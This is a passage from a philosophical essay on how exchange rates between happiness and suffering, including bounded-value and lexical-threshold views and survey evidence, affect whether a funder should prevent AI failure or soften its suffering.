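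If *d* is zero, no finite exchange rate reproduces the view, because no happiness is left to compensate for suffering. This is true of tranquilism if a person cares about nothing else. It is also true of the views described in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies and Positive Lives*, which define better outcomes only by the absence or reduction of bad things. The best split is then the same as for someone who counts only suffering, and it can still include prevention.

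Gloor doesn't present tranquilism as a complete moral theory. People also have goals, such as staying alive, that may matter independently of their experiences. A model that counts only happiness and suffering can therefore leave out some of a tranquilist's reasons to prevent AI failure.

One problem for person-affecting views is that if creating a happy life is neutral, creating a very happy child seems no better than creating a fairly happy one. In AI risk prioritization, this would make it hard to explain why a wonderful future for new people is better than a mediocre one if neither contains suffering.

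### Happiness with an upper limit

A person may care about creating happy lives and still think that each additional one matters less. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a civilization of ten billion perfectly happy people that could become a billion times larger, but only if everyone then experienced some suffering. Most people would probably keep the smaller civilization, although many would gladly double it if every life stayed perfect. The center suggests that they see diminishing returns in happiness. People are much less likely to see diminishing returns in extreme suffering, where another victim seems just as bad however many there already are.

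In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider views on which the value of the future has an upper limit. One reason to want a limit is that without one, a tiny chance of an enormous future can be worth more than a guaranteed good one. They compare a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives in our solar system, to a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future and extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, the gamble is far better, because the nearly ideal future could fill billions of galaxies.

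The limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. If it applied to the value of the whole universe, the exchange rate would be nearly constant for any choice humanity faces. Humanity can probably change that total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance.

Such a view also has to say how happiness and suffering combine:

- **Separate aggregation** adds up all the good things and applies the limit to that total, does the same for the bad things, and then combines the two results.
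- **Joint aggregation** subtracts the bad things from the good ones first and applies the limit to what is left.

Forethought compares a future with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. To compare them numerically, let *g* units of goods be worth 1 − e^(−*g*), which approaches 1 as *g* grows, and let *b* units of bads be worth −(1 − e^(−*b*)), which approaches −1 as *b* grows.

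| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.99995 − 0.63212 = 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.99 | 0.993 |

Separate aggregation favors the future without bads by a wide margin, while joint aggregation slightly favors the future with one bad. Under separate aggregation, the 10 goods provide nearly all the value that goods can provide, but the single bad subtracts a lot of value.

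The exchange rate for a small change is the slope of the curve for bads divided by the slope of the curve for goods, which is e^(*g* − *b*), where *b* here is the number of bads. The rate is 1 in an empty world and e⁹, or about 8,100, in a world with 10 goods and 1 bad. Even that figure understates how hard it is to compensate for more suffering, because the rate keeps rising as goods are added. From that point, unlimited happiness could make up for only about 0.00012 more units of suffering. On the joint view, the rate is always 1, because one more good cancels one more bad.

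### What the limits do to prevention and softening

In the original allocation model, success contains only happiness and failure only suffering. Neither future contains both, so separate and joint aggregation give the same result. Whether suffering also has a limit matters much more than the choice between these methods.

The table below uses the steady-returns example with *G* = 1,000. All three views give happiness and suffering equal weight in small amounts, and each failure contains the same amount of suffering.

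| View | Softening's share if *F*₀ = 1 | Softening's share if *F*₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, constant rate of 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Limit on happiness only | 55% | 100% |
| Same limit on both | 0% | 0% |

If only happiness has a limit, success is worth about 1 instead of 1,000, so suffering makes up much more of the loss from failure. If suffering has the same limit, softening gets no money in this example, however much suffering a failure contains. Cutting the suffering from 10 units to 5 reduces its badness only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Softening could get money only if it were slightly more effective, with *b* above about 2.2. An upper limit on happiness therefore favors softening strongly only if suffering can keep getting worse.

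When a successful future also contains suffering, separate aggregation can make success much less attractive. Forethought imagines a civilization that spans all 10²² stars humanity could reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. Suppose the common-sense utopia, around one star, gets at least halfway to the upper limit. If bads follow a matching curve, one star system's worth of bads gets at least halfway to the lower limit. The civilization then can't be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best feasible future, even if everything else in it is perfect. The same share of today's global wealth, which is $400 trillion according to *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), would be about four millionths of a cent.

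With matching limits, the civilization is still better than extinction as long as it contains more goods than bads. But if only happiness has a limit, a future can become worse than extinction just by getting bigger. In Gloor's example of 99% good lives and 1% bad ones, let *G* be 99 and *S* be 1. That future is worth about 1 − 1 = 0. A future ten times as large, with the same proportions, is worth about 1 − 10 = −9. At a constant rate, by contrast, making a good future larger only makes it better.

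Preventing failure could then be harmful if failure meant a quiet extinction. In the larger future, preventing failure would be good only if failure contained more than 9 units of suffering. Removing the suffering from successful futures would be extremely valuable, because each could then be worth almost 1.

On the joint view, the larger future is worth nearly 1 despite its suffering, so prevention remains almost as valuable. The value of softening a failure, however, varies widely with how it is done. If a failed future contains 1,000 units of suffering and value is limited to between −1 and 1, halving the suffering achieves almost nothing. But adding 1,010 units of happiness without reducing the suffering would raise the future's value from about −1 to about 1, which is as good as preventing the failure.

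### Objections to these limits

Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of jump "scale tipping" and consider it a serious problem for joint aggregation. Suppose *N* goods balance one bad. Then a million galaxies of bads and *N* million galaxies of goods would together be no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. It seems strange that such a small addition could matter so much, given how much suffering would remain.

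Joint aggregation without a lower limit can also favor extinction. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, so a 0.01% chance of the worst would slightly outweigh a 99.99% chance of the best. As with a high constant rate, this weakens the case for preventing pandemics and nuclear wars more than the case for preventing AI failure, because AI failure could itself lead to the worst future.

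A lower limit avoids this result, but it means that adding a vast amount of suffering to a world already close to the limit makes it hardly any worse. On a separate view, even a little extra happiness could then justify the added suffering. On a joint view, it could be justified to flip a coin between vastly more suffering and just enough happiness to cancel the suffering already there.

A further problem with views that limit the value of the difference humanity makes is that, however they combine goods and bads, they can favor one option even when another gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of value. Forethought finds separate aggregation without a meaningful lower limit perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views. That view also favors softening most in the steady-returns example.

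Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes a different kind of limit, which applies to similar experiences. The first happy life of a certain kind adds a lot of value, while the trillionth near-copy may add very little. The view counts goods and bads separately, and by default applies the same limit to suffering. If an AI ran an enormous number of identical worker programs that suffered, shutting some down could have almost no value on this view, even though each suffered as much as the first.

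MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view. If the lower limit were large enough, the problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. Letting suffering add up without limit would remove the problem, but then a tiny chance of even greater suffering could outweigh an almost certain utopia. A lower limit larger in magnitude than the upper one would be a compromise, but no amount of happiness could then outweigh some amounts of varied suffering.

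## What if no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering?

On a lexical threshold view, happiness can make up for milder suffering but not for suffering beyond the threshold, even if the value of happiness has no limit. Knutsson cites Jamie Mayerfeld's judgment that the lifelong bliss of any number of other people could not counterbalance one person's lifelong torture.

### Mogensen's five premises

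In *The weight of suffering* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen derives a view of this kind from premises that many opponents of the view would accept. He compares populations made up of whole lives, some good, some tortured, and some barely bad, meaning just short of worth living.

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
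- **Separability:** adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes how the two compare.
- **The torture premise:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
- **Always outweighable:** adding good lives, however many, makes things worse overall if enough bad lives come with them, even barely bad ones.

Mogensen first shows that if the torture premise holds for ten billion tortured lives, it must also hold for one. If it didn't, then by completeness, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of barely bad lives, say a million. By separability, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as one tortured life plus a million barely bad ones. Replacing the remaining tortured life in the same way gives two million barely bad lives. After ten billion replacements, ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten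 million billion barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise.

The premises imply that adding a trillion blissful lives and one tortured life to any population makes it worse. By the last premise, adding the blissful lives along with enough barely bad lives would make the population worse. The tortured life is worse than all of those barely bad lives together, so adding it with the blissful lives must also make the population worse. The same reasoning works for any number of blissful lives, so some lives are so bad that no amount of well-being in other lives can make up for them.

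Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. But the conclusion is about which populations are better, and people may have other reasons to preserve humanity.

### Which premise is weakest?

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and finds separability almost as compelling a principle. Without separability, whether we should have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

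Completeness is easier to doubt, because some populations may be impossible to rank against each other. But Mogensen needs it only to extend the conclusion from many tortured lives to a single one. Without it, the other premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can make up for. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, so even if that number is ten billion, it would be reached if one in every billion billion of them were tortured.

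Someone who rejects the torture premise can say, as total utilitarians do, that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, but many people find this repugnant. Another option is to say that the two populations cannot be ranked. The other premises would then imply that the immediate end of all sentient life is no worse than a future with enough tortured lives in it, however blissful the other lives are.

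Philosophers have rarely discussed the remaining premise, that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. It is false under lexical total utilitarianism, a theory Mogensen describes. The theory assigns each life two numbers, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for minor pleasures and discomforts. The two are added up separately across a population, and in the simplest version the second total matters only when outcomes tie on the first.

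Suppose a wonderful life is worth (1, 0), a barely bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−100, 0), and the second number matters only when the first numbers tie. One wonderful life then outweighs any number of barely bad lives, and 101 wonderful lives outweigh a tortured one. This restores a finite exchange rate between the worst lives and the best for a funder. But because barely bad lives only break ties, a failed future with trillions of slightly frustrated worker programs would hardly affect the budget.

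### Bergman's argument against offsetting

Aaron Bergman defended a lexical threshold view in 2025 with two claims. The first is that utilitarianism does not by itself imply that enough happiness can offset any suffering. Bergman breaks the theory into five parts: whether an act is right depends on its consequences, only welfare matters, everyone's welfare matters equally, the value of an outcome is the sum of individual welfare, and the best outcome has the highest total. None of these parts specifies what kind of quantity the sum is.

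Bergman's counterexample describes each world by two numbers, the number of instances of catastrophic suffering and the amount of ordinary happiness. A world with fewer catastrophes is always better, and happiness matters only when two worlds have the same number of catastrophes. This ranking satisfies all five parts of the theory, but no amount of happiness can offset a catastrophe. Knutsson gives a similar example with two kinds of bads. Two severe bads and four mild ones, written (−2, −4), are worse than one severe bad and five mild ones, written (−1, −5), because the severe bads are compared first.

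This part of the argument succeeds. Some readers objected that "utilitarian" ordinarily means someone who believes that any bad can be offset, but that objection is about the meaning of a word. The further claim that all welfare fits on one ordinary number line needs its own defense.

Bergman's second claim is that some suffering really cannot be offset. Bergman imagines a perfectly rational, fully informed person who cares only about their own pleasure and pain and will live through every life in the world. What is best for this person is also what a hedonistic utilitarian should consider best overall. Bergman thinks this person would not accept 70 years of the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount of happiness afterward.

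One reader said they would take the deal immediately. Another pointed out that someone may refuse ten billion years of bliss and then refuse 10¹⁰⁰ years with equal confidence. That could mean that no amount would be enough, or that the person cannot imagine the difference between such large numbers, and we can't tell which from the refusals alone. Bergman also points to the testimony of people with cluster headaches, some of whom have considered suicide to escape the pain, and argues that people who are comfortable underestimate how bad suffering can get. This is a good reason to raise the exchange rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is infinite.

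### How small a chance is small enough?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a standard result in decision theory, seems to rule out lexical views. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions must rank gambles as if by giving each outcome a finite number and comparing the expected values, so no outcome could be infinitely bad.

One of the conditions is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a flourishing future, B a quiet extinction and C a future full of extreme suffering. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of C is worth taking for the sake of A, but on Bergman's view it isn't worth taking however small the chance is.

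Bergman therefore rejects continuity. Someone who rejects it can still have complete and transitive preferences, and Bergman argues that nobody could lead them through a series of trades that left them worse off by their own standards. Bergman also accepts the consequence that any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering takes priority, even if the probability is already one in a trillion. The reason is that a one-in-ten-billion chance of a tortured life alongside one guaranteed blissful life is a smaller version of the bargain in which one certain tortured life accompanies ten billion blissful ones, so someone who refuses the larger bargain should also refuse the smaller one.

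If preventing extreme suffering always took priority over happiness, a reader objected, people choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which choice led to less extreme suffering in expectation. Taste would matter only if the two were exactly tied. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues more generally that theories giving one value absolute priority over another risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when outcomes are uncertain.

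Ignoring risks below some cutoff would make the view less demanding, but the ignored risks can add up to one well above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and a thousand AI developers each run an independent risk of one in two million. Each developer may ignore its own risk, although their combined risk is about one in 2,000.

Excessive demands are less of a problem for a funder than for someone buying ice cream, because the funder has already set the money aside to do as much good as possible. But a funder without a cutoff still has to act on tiny differences between estimates that may be little better than guesses.

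### A sequence of small steps

The most common objection to lexical views starts from the idea that severe and mild suffering are the ends of a continuous range. A lexical view might claim that burning at 500°C for a day is worse than being uncomfortably hot at 50°C for any length of time. But ten days at 490°C might be worse than one day at 500°C, a hundred days at 480°C worse again, and so on down to 10⁴⁵ days at 50°C. If every step makes things worse, the last item is worse than the first, and the lexical claim is false.

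Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that it is a mistake to treat the temperatures in this sequence as experiences. Someone exposed to 50°C for long enough would suffer terribly, so the last item is much more than a long series of mildly uncomfortable moments. Vinding suggests drawing the line at suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. That point depends on the person and the duration, and may be fuzzy. This answers the example, but a critic can build another sequence from separate people, each of whom suffers slightly less than the one before.

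Another reply, in Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020), uses a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose that enough stubbed toes would be worse than one or two seconds of torment, but that no number would be worse than three seconds. The sequence from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torment still has no sharp break at any step, because enough repetitions of each item are worse than a single instance of the next.

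Thornley identifies a problem with this reply in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. If a million stubbed toes are worse than a second of torment for one person, transitivity and separability imply that three million are worse than a second of torment for each of three people. No number of people would then create a lexical difference. Mogensen uses the same reasoning to get from ten billion tortured lives to one, so nobody can rely on both Mogensen's proof and this version of Vinding's reply.

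Vinding also allows that the three seconds may have to happen to one person without a pause. In that case, the sharp break returns when we compare suffering across different people. Enough stubbed toes would be worse than two seconds of torment for each of a billion people, but no number of stubbed toes would be worse than three seconds for one person. Three seconds for one person would therefore be worse than two seconds each for any number of people.

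Defenders of lexical views can answer that a small physical change sometimes makes a large difference in value. They can also give up completeness and say that the populations on either side of the break cannot be ranked. Thornley thinks the second answer requires an unusually extreme kind of incomparability. Normally, if a raise makes a slightly longer working week hard to compare with a shorter one, a bigger raise would make the longer week better. Under the second answer, adding more of the slightly milder suffering could make a population hard to compare with one life of the worse kind, but never worse than that life.

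Thornley also argues that views without lexical thresholds have a similar problem. If we add pain to a barely good life one second at a time, the life eventually becomes bad. If every pair of populations can be ranked, there must be a point at which a single life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain. This weakens the objection to lexical views, but I think a lexical threshold matters more to a funder. Moving a life across the line between good and bad changes its value only slightly, while moving it across a lexical threshold can determine how the whole budget is spent.

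Bergman tries to make the break less abrupt by letting the happiness needed for compensation grow without limit as suffering approaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is an intensity of 10, suffering of intensity *s* might require *s*/(10 − *s*) units of happiness. Compensation would then take 1 unit at an intensity of 5, 9 units at 9, 99 units at 9.9 and 999 units at 9.99, while at 10 no amount would be enough. Bergman thinks this steep climb is the radical part of the view, and that the step from there to infinity is comparatively small.

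A reader pointed out that growth without limit doesn't have to end in a threshold, and Bergman accepted the correction. The square of a number, for example, grows without limit but is always finite. The earlier rule that squared the suffering in a life works this way, so someone can accept Bergman's point about rising compensation and still hold a weak view.

The curve also doesn't change how different amounts of suffering compare. One life at an intensity of 10 is still worse than a billion lives at 9.99, because 999 billion units of happiness can offset the billion lives, but no finite amount can offset the one at 10.

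### Where should the threshold be?

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a reply to Bergman, turns this into a dilemma. If the threshold is a level of intensity, someone could threaten to cause one instance of extreme suffering unless a believer in the view inflicted slightly milder suffering on a million people. The believer would have to agree, however high the number rose. The paper presents this as worse than the trades that ordinary utilitarians accept, because nobody gets any happiness in return.

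If the threshold is instead a total amount of suffering, many small pains can add up to it. Once they have, one more pinprick outweighs any amount of happiness, as it does for a lexical negative utilitarian. Whether an ice cream is worth a pinprick could then depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago. This violates separability, so Mogensen's argument does not support such a view. A threshold of intensity has much the same practical effect if it is set very low. Almost any large project affects the expected number of broken hips, so if a broken hip lies beyond the threshold, the happiness a project creates will rarely determine whether it is worth doing.

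Bergman replies that calling the million milder cases "more suffering" assumes the single scale that is in dispute. Bergman also doubts that suffering just below the threshold would feel almost the same as suffering above it. Small improvements need not add up to a large one. For example, subtracting a third from 1, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, never brings the total down to 0.2.

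Another reader described a harder case. In the first option, 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold are followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. The second option shortens the extreme suffering by an hour, but all of the humans and pigs then suffer just below the threshold. The view seems to imply that the second option is better. Bergman suggested that life just below the threshold might be radically different from life above it, but was unsure and had moved some way toward thinking that the second claim, about what can be offset, was wrong.

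A high threshold makes the view easier to accept in ordinary cases. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Mogensen suspects that readers object mainly to using the child for other people's benefit. If the child lived far away and the city's happiness did not depend on the misery, Mogensen would not find it obvious that people should destroy that happiness to help the child. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, so the threshold could be much higher. Mogensen notes that it could even be so high that nobody can be confident any life will ever reach it.

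### The allocation model without a finite rate

To put a lexical threshold view into the allocation model, let *E*(*y*) be the average amount of suffering beyond the threshold in a failed future. If successful futures contain none, the funder first minimizes

p(x) × E(y)

Happiness and milder suffering matter only when two splits leave exactly the same amount of expected extreme suffering.

This is the limit of the model with a finite rate. With a finite *w* for extreme suffering, and leaving milder suffering aside, the expected loss is *p*(*x*) × [*G* + *wE*(*y*)]. Dividing by *w* doesn't change which split is best, and gives

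p(x) × [G/w + E(y)]

As *w* grows, *G*/*w* shrinks toward zero, leaving only the extreme suffering. Suppose all the suffering in the earlier examples lies beyond the threshold. In the steady-returns example, anyone with a rate above about 2,460 chooses the same split as someone with no finite rate. With diminishing returns, someone with a rate of 100,000 spends 49% of the budget on softening, compared with 50% on the lexical view. Spending 49% instead of 50% raises expected extreme suffering by only about 0.015%.

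Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, describes people who would accept a lexical view only in practice. They think that enough mild suffering could in theory be worse than one instance of the most extreme suffering, but that the reachable universe could never contain that much. A funder can therefore often act on a lexical view without deciding whether the exchange rate is infinite or just very large.

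The lexical funder and a funder with a finite rate can choose differently when prevention and softening are almost equally effective against extreme suffering. In the steady-returns formula, let *a* be 2 and *b* be 2.01. Spending everything on prevention leaves 13.5% of the expected extreme suffering, and spending everything on softening leaves 13.4%. The lexical funder therefore spends everything on softening, even though prevention would cut a 50% probability of failure to about 7%. If *G* is a thousand times the extreme suffering in an unsoftened failure, a funder with a finite rate would need a rate of about 1.5 million to spend everything on softening. If *a* and *b* were exactly equal, every split would leave the same extreme suffering, so the lexical funder would decide on the basis of happiness and spend everything on prevention.

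Even without a tie, prevention gets half of the budget when returns diminish, the same share it gets from someone who counts only suffering. Vinding argues more broadly that the best way to reduce extreme suffering becomes less promising as more people fund it, so a large effort would spread across many kinds of work, including research, improving values and increasing the ability to cooperate.

The funder might have another reason to fund prevention. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that Mogensen's conclusion is only about how tortured lives compare with good lives, not with other bads such as killing. Suppose the funder considers the deaths in an AI takeover as bad as the extreme suffering that would follow. If softening cannot prevent the deaths, the deaths replace *G* in the model, and suffering makes up half of the loss from a failure. With diminishing returns, softening's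 share then falls from 50% to 15%, even though happiness still matters only as a tiebreaker.

On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make prevention good if futures where it succeeds contain even slightly more extreme suffering than futures where it fails. The risk of a near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds but extreme suffering results, is therefore a strong reason against careless alignment work.

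### Which failure should a funder soften first?

The placing of the threshold matters most when failures differ in kind. Consider two invented types of AI failure, with intensity measured on a scale from 0 to 10:

- **Widespread failure:** a 20% chance of a future in which a million worker programs suffer at an intensity of 4.
- **Rare failure:** a 1% chance of a future in which a conflict between AIs leaves a thousand minds suffering at an intensity of 9.

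Three projects cost the same. One would halve the number of suffering minds in the widespread failure, another would halve it in the rare failure, and the third, a prevention project, would cut the probability of each failure by a tenth. A successful future contains 100 million units of happiness and no suffering. Below the threshold, the amount of suffering is its intensity times the number of minds, and each unit cancels one unit of happiness.

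| Threshold | Softening the widespread failure | Softening the rare failure | Prevention | Funded first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 fewer minds beyond it | 5 fewer | 20,001 fewer | Softening the widespread failure |
| 6 | none | 5 fewer | 1 fewer | Softening the rare failure |
| 9.5 | worth 400,000 units | worth 45 units | worth about 2.2 million units | Prevention |

With a threshold of 3, both kinds of suffering have priority, and the widespread failure comes first because it affects far more minds. At 6, the suffering of the million worker programs only breaks ties, so the funder helps the few minds in the rare failure instead. At 9.5, neither failure crosses the threshold, so happiness and suffering trade one for one, and prevention comes first because it saves so much happiness.

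The table assumes that the funder knows how intensely each mind would suffer, which nobody does. Vinding compares helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer beyond the threshold, with helping a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The small beings come first because the expected number who can suffer that badly is 100 million, compared with 510,000 of the larger ones.

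The same reasoning can reverse the result in the middle row of the table. Suppose the threshold is 6 and the funder thinks there is a 1% chance that the worker programs suffer more intensely than that. Softening the widespread failure would then spare 1,000 minds from extreme suffering in expectation, compared with 5 for the rare failure. The widespread failure takes priority whenever that chance is above one in 20,000. A funder with a high threshold may therefore still focus on suffering that looks moderate, because there is a lot of it and its intensity is uncertain.

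## What exchange rates do people accept?

These models don't supply their own exchange rates, and nobody can look one up, since happiness and suffering may have no natural units. But researchers can ask people which trades between the two they would accept. Answers range from weighing them equally to saying that no amount of happiness would be enough, and much of this variation comes from how researchers ask the question.

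### How many happy people make up for an unhappy one?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of online experiments with ordinary Americans. In the first, 474 people imagined a world with 1,000 inhabitants. Some inhabitants were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants said what percentage would need to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that every inhabitant alternated between the two states, and they required happiness 75% of the time. Women required more happiness than men (78% against 72%), but participants' own mood made no difference.

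A rate of 3 seems low for a comparison between love and torture. One reason is that averaging percentages hides the highest rates. If one person answers 51% (a rate of about 1) and another answers 99% (a rate of 99), the average answer is 75%, which suggests a rate of 3.

In a second experiment, with 356 people, the researchers varied the intensity of both states. They showed participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable.

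| Happy inhabitants | Unhappy inhabitants | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |

People asked for more happiness when the happiness and suffering were both extreme than when both were mild, which gives some support to the idea that the exchange rate rises with severity. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

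These ratios are between numbers of people, whereas the allocation model uses units of happiness and suffering. The scale described +1 as very mild happiness. If participants took the numbers literally, those who accepted 4.5 mildly happy people for each extremely unhappy one accepted 4.5 units of happiness for 100 units of suffering, a rate of 0.045. Those who wanted 1.6 extremely happy people for each mildly unhappy one wanted about 160 units of happiness per unit of suffering, a rate more than 3,500 times as high. Even if "mild" meant 10 instead of 1, the rates would be about 0.45 and 16. Each participant saw only one combination, so no one gave contradictory answers, but people seem to adjust for intensity far less than the scale requires.

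A third experiment, with 278 people, came closer to isolating moral weight. The researchers told participants that both states were mild and equally intense, and that anyone in this world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. Participants still wanted about 61% happiness, a rate of roughly 1.5. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which amounts to equal weight. For those who judged whole lives, a higher answer meant that some lives were bad on balance even though the people living them would call them good. Ord considers this kind of result absurd, but many participants accepted it.

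### Adding people and pressing buttons

Caviola and colleagues also asked how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person. The 157 participants rated adding the happy person 5.06 and adding the unhappy person 3.08 on a seven-point scale, almost equally far from the neutral point of 4. A follow-up with 369 people gave symmetrical results whether the world was initially empty or held ten billion people.

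Taken at face value, this is a rate of 1, and it suggests that most people don't share Narveson's view that creating happy people is neutral. But a seven-point scale is a poor way to find a rate, because someone who thinks an unhappy life is a hundred times as bad as a happy life is good could still answer "much worse" for one and "much better" for the other, which are equally far from the middle.

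In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants demanded much more happiness before they would push a button to create a population than before they would judge it good. In one pilot with 172 people, the median participant wanted 1,000 generally happy people to make up for 10 who generally suffer, a rate of 100 to 1.

The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman got more extreme answers in an earlier pilot. They asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. The shortest period of pleasure anyone would accept was 800 minutes. When the pleasure would instead go to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number would be enough.

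Some of the refusals may reflect a rule against harming one person to benefit another rather than an exchange rate. A funder who chooses between prevention and softening isn't inflicting pain on anyone, so the lower rates may be more relevant. But someone who sees preventing extinction as creating a future with victims in it may feel more like the person at the button. The difference can change the recommendation. In the earlier two-project example, where the threshold was 12.5, a rate of 3 favors prevention and a rate of 100 favors softening.

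### Althaus's question

David Althaus had earlier proposed his own question in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. You can create a world in which *X* people live in a utopia, free of involuntary suffering, where everyone is extremely kind, intelligent and compassionate. The world would also contain 100 people in extreme suffering. What is the smallest *X* for which you would want to create it?

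The exchange rate is *X* divided by 100. Someone who answers 10,000 has a rate of 100, and someone who says no number is enough has no finite rate. The button studies suggest that this question, which is about creating a world, would produce higher answers than asking whether the same world is good. Althaus expects that the answers would also change if the question said "preserving" instead of "creating", or if it were about good and bad periods within one life.

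He therefore suggests giving a few hundred effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good, about thirty dilemmas that vary in the intensity and duration of the suffering, among other features. For each dilemma, researchers would rank the participants by their answers. If the same people ranked high throughout, the idea of a general exchange rate would be useful even though the absolute numbers changed with the wording. If they didn't, a model with a single *w* would misrepresent most participants.

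### Heaven, hell and oblivion

A survey of blog readers is a rough test of whether such a general tendency exists. For Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016), 1,090 people answered questions about when they would prefer suffering to death, with instructions to choose whatever would make them selfishly happier. One question was how certain they would need to be of going to heaven to prefer a world with both heaven and hell to one where death ends in oblivion.

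If oblivion is worth zero, we can convert each answer into an exchange rate. A person who needs a probability *q* of heaven treats hell as *q*/(1 − *q*) times as bad as heaven is good. Someone who needs 90% has a rate of 9, and someone who needs 99% has a rate of 99. The 320 people who demanded certain salvation accepted no finite rate, at least for their own afterlife. Another 69 people would accept certain damnation, so they apparently considered hell no worse than oblivion.

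The survey also asked whether people would rather die painlessly and immediately or work 16 hours a day as a McDonald's cashier for the rest of their lives, and whether they would prefer 120 mostly unhappy years to ten happy ones. Slate Star Codex found that most of these answers were correlated, but not strongly, and that they had almost no correlation with views on the ethics of creating new sentient beings. These results suggest that a single question is probably a poor way to measure a person's exchange rate.

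Vague wording may explain part of the weakness. One reader commented that some depictions of hell sound fairly entertaining, so 60/40 odds of heaven would be enough to risk them, while the really bad ones would require near-certainty of heaven. That reader's rate could be 1.5 or practically unlimited, depending on which hell they pictured.

### How much worse is the worst experience?

An exchange rate for extreme suffering also depends on how intense that suffering can get. In a survey reported in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), 97 adults recalled their most painful and second most painful experiences and estimated how many times worse the most painful one was. They did the same for pleasure. The median answer was 2 for both, and at least three-quarters of the respondents whose answers were clear enough to analyze gave 1.5 or more.

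The paper argues from this that the most intense pains and pleasures are probably at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, since seven doublings give a factor of 128. But the argument assumes that experiences farther down the list are also separated by gaps of that size, and the gap between a person's two most extreme experiences may be unusually large. Respondents also relied on memory, sometimes of events long past.

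In the survey, more than 85% of respondents gave a larger ratio between two pains than their own 0-to-10 pain scores implied. For example, a person might score two pains at 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, but describe the first as twice as bad. The top of the scale seems to cover very different intensities of pain, so a model that used pain scores as units of suffering would understate how bad the worst suffering is.

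*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) proposes that each step on a pleasure or pain scale multiplies the intensity. One example is the sting scale created by Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who let more than 80 species of insects sting him. A honeybee scores 2, a harvester ant 3 and a bullet ant 4, and Schmidt says that a sting at one level is equivalent to about ten at the level below. Anyone who would accept a honeybee sting in exchange for an hour of pleasure should then want about 100 hours for a bullet ant sting. The tenfold ratio is one person's judgment, though Schmidt has more experience of stings than most people.

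These findings don't show that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure. The median ratio was the same for both, and Gómez-Emilsson thinks pleasure has a similarly wide range.

A more recent approach replaces the scale with money. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* reports that researchers exposed more than 300 volunteers to mild pain, then asked them either to rate it or to say how much they would want to be paid to go through it again. The payments were a more reliable measure of pain than the ratings. The volunteers had also just felt the pain they were pricing, unlike most people who answer questions about torture. But a poor person may accept less money than a rich one for the same pain, and we can't infer the price of agony from the price of mild pain.

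### What distorts the answers?

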